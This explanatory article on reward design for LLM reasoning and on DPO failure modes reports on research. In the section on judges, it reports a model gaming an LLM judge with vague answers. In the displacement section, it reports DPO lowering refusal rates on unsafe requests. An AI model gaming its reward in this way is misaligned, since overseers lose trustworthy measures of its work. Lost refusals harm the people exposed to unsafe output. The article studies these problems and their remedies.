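Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model. With 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%. The larger model also learned faster with VeriFree, which they attribute to lower variance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variance, because the verifier accepted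 equivalent answers and its reward included penalties for format and answer length.

### Rewards for longer answers

A reference answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in ten billion and a log-probability of −21.1. If training raised every token's probability to 0.91, the log-probability would rise by 2.2, but the probability would rise by only about 6 in a billion, so a reward equal to the probability would hardly change.

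The next table applies four rewards to this answer and to a pair of three-token answers from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025). *RLPR* uses the pair to show how strongly one unlikely token, such as the first word of a synonym, can affect a score. T is the number of tokens in the reference answer, and p_t is the probability of token t.

| Reward | Formula | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 200 tokens at 0.9 |
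|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | Π_t p_t | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 7 × 10^−10 |
| Log-probability | Σ_t log p_t | −5.07 | −3.46 | −21.1 |
| Log-probability per token | (1/T) Σ_t log p_t | −1.69 | −1.15 | −0.105 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (1/T) Σ_t p_t | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.9 |

The small change in the first token multiplies the probability by five but raises the mean by only 0.013. The mean therefore penalises synonyms only lightly, but it penalises errors just as lightly. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer are certain and the decisive digit has a probability of 0.01, the mean is 0.90, although the model would almost never write the correct answer.

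The log-probability also has a weakness, because the direct part of its gradient has a weight of 1 after every chain, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that ends with seven apples when the correct answer is six. Training would still push the model to write "6" after that chain, which might teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this update a low weight because "6" is improbable after that chain.

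JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, largely avoids this weakness without bringing back tiny rewards. It samples n chains and uses the logarithm of their average probability:

log [(1/n) Σ_i p(a* | x, z_i)]

Tang and colleagues want to maximise the log of a*'s average probability over all reasoning, which for the two chains is log 0.42, or −0.87. The average log-probability reward is lower, at −1.42, because of Jensen's inequality. The group version averages −1.18 for n = 2 and −1.01 for n = 4, and approaches −0.87 as n grows.

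Suppose the program samples four chains, after which the reference answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With leave-one-out baselines, the gradients get these weights:

| Reward | Good chain | Each poor chain | Answer after the good chain | Answer after each poor chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.200 | −0.067 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Log-probability | +0.549 | −0.183 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
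| JEPO | +1.099 | −0.201 | 0.750 | 0.083 |

JEPO and the probability reward both train on the answer nine times as strongly after the good chain as after a poor one. If a longer reference answer made all four probabilities a billion times smaller, every weight in the first row would shrink by the same factor, and the other two rows would not change.

In practice, Tang and colleagues rescale these weights and multiply the direct part by a coefficient. The best coefficient was around 1 for longer answers but between 0 and 0.01 for short ones, so nearly all the learning on short answers came from the score-function part. On the MATH benchmark, JEPO with four samples matched the test accuracy of reinforcement learning with a symbolic checker but did less well on the training problems.

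### Ranking and filtering

NOVER ranks the chains within a group by the perplexity of the reference answer and uses only their order. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the answer's log-probability per token, so lower is better. Before taking the exponential, NOVER divides the log-probability by 1 plus the logarithm of the reasoning's length. For questions with an objectively correct answer, only the best chain gets a reward of 1. For open-ended tasks, the rewards fall in equal steps from the best chain to the worst. A very improbable answer causes no difficulty because the rewards don't depend on the size of the perplexity.

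Dividing by length favours long reasoning. If the reference answer has an average log-probability of −1 per token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. A separate efficiency reward counters this by favouring chains that are shorter than others and also have lower perplexity. Liu and colleagues found that training failed without this reward and the other safeguards, with some models writing ever longer, garbled reasoning and others almost ceasing to reason.

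With all the safeguards, NOVER raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on seven datasets from 31.1% to 47.3%, compared with 38.9% for fine-tuning on the reference answers. The datasets include open-ended questions, story writing and translation. Fine-tuning did better on questions with false premises, scoring 29.7% to NOVER's 23.4%. The base model rarely declined to answer such questions, so sampling gave NOVER few refusals to reward.

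RLPR adds two steps to the mean token probability. First, it subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning and sets negative results to zero. Subtracting the same number from every chain's score would alone make no difference under a group baseline, so the effect comes from the cut at zero, which treats all chains that make the answer less probable as equally bad. Second, it drops prompts on which the chains earn nearly equal rewards, using a threshold that follows the recent average spread of rewards.

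Yu and colleagues trained three models on 77,000 prompts that included no mathematics questions. The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks of general and mathematical reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, a system with a trained verifier model averaged 52.0, and VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues retrained with its published code, averaged 49.4. On TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, RLPR scored 55.4 and VeriFree scored 47.6. The methods also differ in filtering, training data and how they update the model, so RLPR's lead does not show that a mean is better than a product.

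They differ in the gradient too. RLPR and NOVER both treat the reward as a constant, which leaves out the direct part of the gradient. They train the model to write reasoning that makes the reference answer probable, but they don't directly train it to write that answer.

### A comparison on the same models and data

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared most of these rewards under the same conditions. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. Two datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check. The table gives accuracy in per cent with groups of 32 chains, first for greedy decoding of the answer and then for sampling at a temperature of 1.

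| Model and dataset | Checked answer | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

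With greedy decoding, the four rewards give similar results, while fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning reaches only 10% to 18%. Results for the probability and its per-token mean differ by at most one point, which suggests that RLPR's large lead over VeriFree came mostly from something other than this choice of reward. Each figure averages only two training runs.

With sampling instead of greedy decoding, the ranking changes and the log-probability reward falls 7 to 13 points behind the checked-answer reward. A logarithm heavily penalises a model that gives the correct answer almost no probability, so training leaves some probability on every plausible answer. Sampling sometimes picks the less likely answers, which greedy decoding ignores. Training with the log-probability reward did give the reference answers a lower perplexity, 2.2 for Llama on MATH compared with 13.9 after training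 with checked answers. With groups of four chains instead of 32, the log-probability reward was behind the checked-answer reward in three of the four settings even with greedy decoding.

The other two datasets have no checker. NuminaProof contains long mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long responses. For both, the table gives the perplexity of the reference answers, followed by the average number of reasoning tokens, including formatting.

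| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
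| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

Training with the probability reward stalled on the proofs, as expected from the calculation for 200 tokens. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and only partly improved Qwen. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used leave-one-out baselines, which do not rescale the rewards. Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore their size. But the chain with the highest probability would often dominate its group, because a difference of 5 in log-probability, which is small for a proof, is a factor of 148 in probability.

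Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the log-probability reward is the only one that performs well in every setting. On long answers, however, it did no better than fine-tuning, and the model reached that level with almost no reasoning. Its reasoning chains shrank to a few tokens early in training and stayed short, whereas on the short-answer datasets they shrank at first and then grew back.

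A plausible cause of the initial drop is that the score-function part favoured short chains, because the untrained models gave the reference answer a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning on the same question. A penalty for short reasoning or for departing from the original model kept the chains longer but made the reference answers less probable. In another experiment, Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained a model to predict reference answers after its own reasoning. Its chains then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning.

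This may depend on the amount of computation. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on proofs, after roughly ten times as much training with larger batches. NOVER also kept its reasoning and beat fine-tuning on tasks with long references. It had no direct answer part, and a judge model marked its responses. On the long-answer datasets, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted the reference text, so their results don't show which model would write the best proofs.

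### Correct answers in other words

All these rewards measure the probability of one text. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After one chain, the model writes "8/5" with probability 0.4 and "1.6" with probability 0.5, so it is right 90% of the time. After another, it writes "8/5" with probability 0.6 and is otherwise wrong. A reward based on the reference alone is higher for the second chain. A group baseline or a ranking would not correct this, because the model gives the other wording a different probability after each chain.

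An exact remedy would add up the probabilities of all correct wordings. Tang and colleagues think this would take too much computation in general, since a program would have to list every answer that a checker accepts. They concede that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage when a good checker exists.

Zhou and colleagues reply that one reference is enough in practice. They collected equivalent answers to MATH problems by sampling from a stronger model and keeping those that a checker accepted. Training on the extended set improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model only slightly. This is good evidence for their claim when answers are short and mathematical, since such answers have few common forms. The direct part also helps there by teaching the model to prefer the reference's form, which leaves less probability for the others.

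Yu and colleagues point out that checkers also make mistakes with wording, and give an example in which a rule and a verifier model both reject correct answers phrased differently from the reference. Liu and colleagues found judges even less reliable as a source of rewards. When a general-purpose model judged the answers during training, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write vague answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy on a set of web questions fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. Accuracy was 21.6% with a stricter prompt for the judge, 30.0% with a purpose-built verifier and 36.6% with NOVER. The purpose-built verifier came much closer to the reference-based methods in experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, so the large gap here may depend on the setup.

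None of these replies is fully convincing for a proof or an essay, because far too many texts would be acceptable. For stories meant to teach social skills, Liu and colleagues instead had the model write a story and then an assessment of it, and used a set of criteria for a good story as the reference. The story takes the place of the reasoning z, so no particular story counts as the correct one. Accuracy rose from 50.8% with reference stories to 64.4% with criteria, and human readers who compared 100 examples preferred the stories produced with criteria on every criterion.

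## Whether a better score changes what the model writes

Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged training on long answers by the probability of the reference text. Users see only the text that the model decodes, and a better score for a given candidate does not guarantee better decoded text.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, measured relative to the reference model. The margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss does not measure the absolute probability of the preferred response, which is how often the model would write exactly that text. It also does not measure the chance that the model writes either the preferred response or another that is just as good, which is what matters to a user.

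Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response B from −4.5 to −4.7 and that of the rejected response A from −4.0 to −5.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of B over A | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Probability of B | 1.11% | 0.91% |
| Probability of A | 1.83% | 0.41% |
| Probability of all other responses | 97.06% | 98.68% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.630 |

B's log-probability has risen by 1.3 relative to A's, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.13), or 0.630. The loss has fallen and B now ranks above A, but the model writes B less often than before. About 1.6% of the total probability has moved from A and B to other responses, which may be better or worse.

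### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Both kinds occur even with one prompt and one-token responses. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

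| Model | Preferred, rejected | Fall in probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it more likely to answer "Yes". The model computes each token's logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by that token's own vector. Suppose the token vectors are single numbers, −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. Adding 1 to the hidden vector changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes".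 The logit for "No" rises by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but the logit for "Yes" rises by 2 relative to "No".

This example holds the token vectors fixed. Training also adjusts them, which directly raises "No" and lowers "Never". Displacement therefore occurs only if the effect through the hidden vector is strong enough to outweigh this direct effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_B be the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of the preferred response, and S_A the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

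CHES = S_B · S_A − S_B · S_B

The score is positive when S_A extends further than S_B in S_B's direction. To test the score, the researchers sorted preference pairs by it and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the preferred responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not predict the falls.

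Displacement led models to refuse fewer unsafe requests after training meant to make them refuse more. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, much like the pair "No" and "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test requests.

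### Other explanations

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to pairs whose two responses are similar, though they measure similarity in different ways. *DPO-Shift* (2025) connects the similarity to how people build preference datasets. For UltraFeedback, several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 chooses between their answers. *DPO-Shift* also finds displacement on test data, not only on the training pairs.

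Preferred responses can also lose probability because different pairs influence each other. Kim and colleagues prove that, if responses did not affect each other, a gradient step would raise a response's probability whenever its win rate in the data exceeded the win rate implied by the model. A response that wins every comparison should therefore always gain probability. It did with a single pair, but when they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to responses with related meanings, because an update that lowers the probability of one also lowers that of others. However, the one-prompt experiments show that displacement doesn't require many pairs.

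*Rethinking DPO* (2025) bases its explanation on the slope of the logarithm. That slope is 1/p, so the rejected response's influence on the loss grows as its probability p shrinks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller probability also changes less when the logits change, by a factor of p that offsets the 1/p.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument, based on the KL penalty. It proves that a penalty covering only the responses in the data leads to the same DPO loss as the usual penalty over all responses. If a response's probability changes by a factor t, the narrower penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model under the narrower penalty cuts every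 response in the data to 37% of its original probability or less. In the example, B would fall from 1.11% to at most 0.41%. The proof concerns optimal models, so it shows that the loss is compatible with displacement but doesn't show that gradient descent must cause it.

### Results of the remedies

Razin and colleagues tried two remedies on the refusal task. They either kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or added a next-token loss on the preferred response, which penalises any fall in its absolute probability. Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering stopped working when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so most of this dataset was unsuitable for DPO.

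Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead, replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, β becomes β/t, so if a response's probability halves, its β doubles. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The table gives the trained model's win rate in per cent.

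| Training epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch continued to lose it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented damage from long training, but its summaries were hardly better than those of the model before training, with a win rate of 51%. The settings were standard for DPO and not tuned for SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates of 29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO.

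Methods that keep the preferred response probable can even produce worse output than plain DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests whether remedies for displacement help with difficult preference pairs. Plain DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.37%, compared with 4.25% for DPO with an added next-token loss and 4.56% for Cal-DPO, which calibrates the implicit reward to stop the preferred response from losing probability.

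Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalised DPO loss plus a next-token loss on the preferred response, then measured both the scores and the decoded answers. The preferred responses' scores stayed roughly constant, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from a fall in the rejected responses' scores. The model answered three kinds of question about company filings with greedy decoding. Averaged over eight training runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points for extracting facts, 3.52 points for writing tool calls and 30 points for choosing one of five labels.

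Most of the preference pairs favoured long prose answers, so the model may have become less likely to write only a label. Yuan did not train a version without the next-token loss, so it is unclear which part of the objective caused the damage. The result does show that answers to other kinds of prompt can get worse even when the probability of the preferred responses stays steady.

Mathematics is a particular concern because few responses are correct, so if a correct solution loses probability, wrong ones are likely to gain it. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that late in DPO training on reasoning, the implicit reward stopped growing for correct responses and dropped sharply for incorrect ones. It argues that DPO is insufficient for reasoning because learning to avoid one wrong solution does not teach the model to write a correct one.

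### Ranking accuracy and win rates

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports values below 60% on most common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four models trained on preferences scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Two were trained with DPO and two with reinforcement learning, so the problem is not limited to DPO. With perfect training on true human preferences, the same models would typically have scored from 93% to 99%.

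Much of this gap comes from the reference model. If its log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.668 for c = 0.5, the difference between A and B, and 0.0067 for c = 50. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on conversation data and stopped at the lowest validation loss. By then, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

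*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports ranking accuracies of 65% to 82% for four models trained with DPO, measured on UltraFeedback pairs of the same kind as the training data. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences in quality, they averaged only 53% to 56%. For Mistral 7B, accuracy was 89.8% when the preferred response also had the better style and 18.7% when it had the worse style. A score this far below chance means the model ranked responses largely by style.

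The next table compares average ranking accuracy on RM-Bench with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in per cent. The models are the versions without earlier instruction tuning. AMaPO, Deng and colleagues' method, gives larger updates to wrongly ranked pairs.

| Method | Mistral 7B, ranking | Mistral 7B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, ranking | Llama 3 8B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
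| DPO | 55.8 | 15.1 | 54.6 | 18.2 |
| SimPO | 56.5 | 21.5 | 56.9 | 22.0 |
| α-DPO | 58.4 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 21.7 |
| AMaPO | 58.1 | 24.3 | 58.6 | 26.4 |

DPO has the lowest value in every column, which suggests some connection between ranking accuracy and writing quality. But with Mistral, α-DPO ranked the pairs most accurately and still had a win rate 7 points below AMaPO's. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing between the better methods.

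The connection also changes during training. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the model's parameters had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margin further damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

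*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a simpler reason for the weak connection. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either response. In the example, A and B together have only 1.3% of the model's probability after training, so we can infer little from their order about the remaining 98.7%.

### Length

A scores higher than B on the sum of log-probabilities (−4.0 against −4.5), but B scores higher than A on the average per token (−1.5 against −2.0). Whether this pair counts as correctly ranked therefore depends on which score is used. In Chen and colleagues' data, switching from the sum to the average raised ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm from 40–42% to 53–54%. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their sums.

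Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy with the full probability but treat the per-token average as equivalent. The two are equivalent only when the responses have equal length, as A and B show, so it is unclear which one their accuracies for SimPO and AMaPO are based on.

SimPO, introduced by Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, trains on the average. For the pair in the example, with T_A and T_B for the numbers of tokens, its loss is

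−log σ( (β/T_B) log p(B) − (β/T_A) log p(A) − γ )

where γ is a margin that the preferred response should exceed. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474. If the same formula used sums, it would be −log σ(−1.5), or 1.701, and the pair would get more than twice the weight.

The argument for averaging is that a sum lets length affect the result. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 200-token response would gain 2 and a 90-token response 0.9. If the longer response was the preferred one, a loss based on sums would improve even though the model had learned nothing about quality. Yuan normalised for this reason. In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the preferred response had about 200 words and the rejected one no more than about 100.

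SimPO also had a higher win rate than DPO with all four models in Deng and colleagues' tests. This supports the method as a whole, but SimPO also removes the reference model and adds a margin, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the average.

Chen and colleagues object to the average, arguing that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised probability. The model samples according to the sum, so before training it writes A 1.65 times as often as B, whatever their averages are. Predictable text can also raise an average. If A ended with a third token that had a probability of nearly 1, its average would rise from −2.0 to −1.33 and overtake B's, although the model would be no more likely to write it.

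Normalised margins can also hide very large changes. Yuan's margin of 7, at β = 0.5, corresponds to a fall of about 14 in log-probability for each token of the rejected text, or 1,400 for a response of 100 tokens. (The margin was about 3 when Yuan measured it without the compressed number format used in training.)

### Different wordings of one answer

Equivalent wordings such as "8/5" and "1.6" split an answer's probability, so the most probable text may not express the most probable answer. Suppose a model can write the right answer in ten ways, each with a probability of 2%, and a wrong answer in one way, with a probability of 5%. The wrong text has the highest score of the eleven, but sampling produces the right answer four times as often.

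The same split makes displacement harder to measure. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the log-probability of "Yes" fell by 3.5, but the lost probability went mainly to versions with a lowercase letter or a leading space, a difference a user would hardly notice. In the example with A and B, if an eighth of the probability that left the pair went to rewordings of B, the model would be as likely as before to give B's answer.

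Tests of decoded text have a similar problem. At one point in Yuan's training runs, accuracy at extracting facts appeared to fall to 61.6% because the model had begun to write section names differently, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When the scoring accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

No single score can measure how likely a model is to answer well. One can estimate this by sampling responses and judging their meaning. The estimate also counts good responses that appear in no preference pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO does not directly raise the probability of responses outside the preference pairs.

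### Decoding with the log-ratio

Greedy decoding changes only when a different token becomes the most probable at some step, so training can improve many scores without changing the output. Even perfect training would not always make the better response more probable. If B's reward exceeded A's by 0.03, with β = 0.1, optimal training would raise B's log-probability relative to A's by 0.3. A starts 0.5 ahead, so the model would still write A 1.22 times as often as B.

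The log-ratio, log p_θ − log p_ref, removes this initial lead. It is the implicit reward divided by β, and in this case it ranks B first. Chen and colleagues consider the ranking by probability more important in practice because models sample from their probabilities, not the log-ratio.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) generates text using the log-ratio between the DPO model and the model it was trained from. At each step, the method runs both models and keeps the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the top token's. From these, it picks the token with the highest ratio of DPO-model probability to starting-model probability. The table shows one step with invented probabilities.

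| Token | Before DPO | After DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| "about" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| "zebra" | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

Greedy decoding picks "probably", while Alignment-Aware Decoding picks "about" because training raised its probability by half. The filter excludes "zebra", which has the highest ratio but a probability below the threshold of 0.045. Without the filter, tiny changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens would dominate the selection, and the text would usually degenerate.

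Berdoz and colleagues tested Alignment-Aware Decoding with four models on six preference datasets. For most datasets, they trained the DPO models on a tenth of the training data and scored the outputs with a reward model trained on all of it. The method earned the highest average reward in every case. For Llama 8B on UltraFeedback, its reward was 2.22, compared with 0.98 for greedy decoding and 1.06 for best-of-2, which takes about the same computation.

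Reward models can favour text that people don't, so other judges are more informative. With two publicly available OLMo 2 models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding to greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 71.5% and 75.2% of cases. Human raters who compared outputs from a Llama 3B model preferred it in 58.7% of cases. The human study had 502 judgments across four comparisons. If they were evenly divided, the margin of error on the 58.7% is about nine points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. With the smallest model on one dataset, however, GPT-4 preferred the method to greedy decoding only 44% of the time.

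These gains came from decoding alone, since both methods used the same trained parameters. DPO had therefore stored preference information that greedy decoding did not use. Further training can transfer some of it to ordinary decoding. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again with Alignment-Aware responses as preferred and ordinary samples as rejected. A model trained on only a tenth of the human data then performed nearly as well as one trained on all of it.

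The method needs two passes per token and the exact model that DPO started from. Replacing that model with a smaller general-purpose one, as in an earlier technique called contrastive decoding, cut the reward on one dataset from 5.9 to 2.8 or less. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimising an external reward without preserving the log-ratio that their method relies on.
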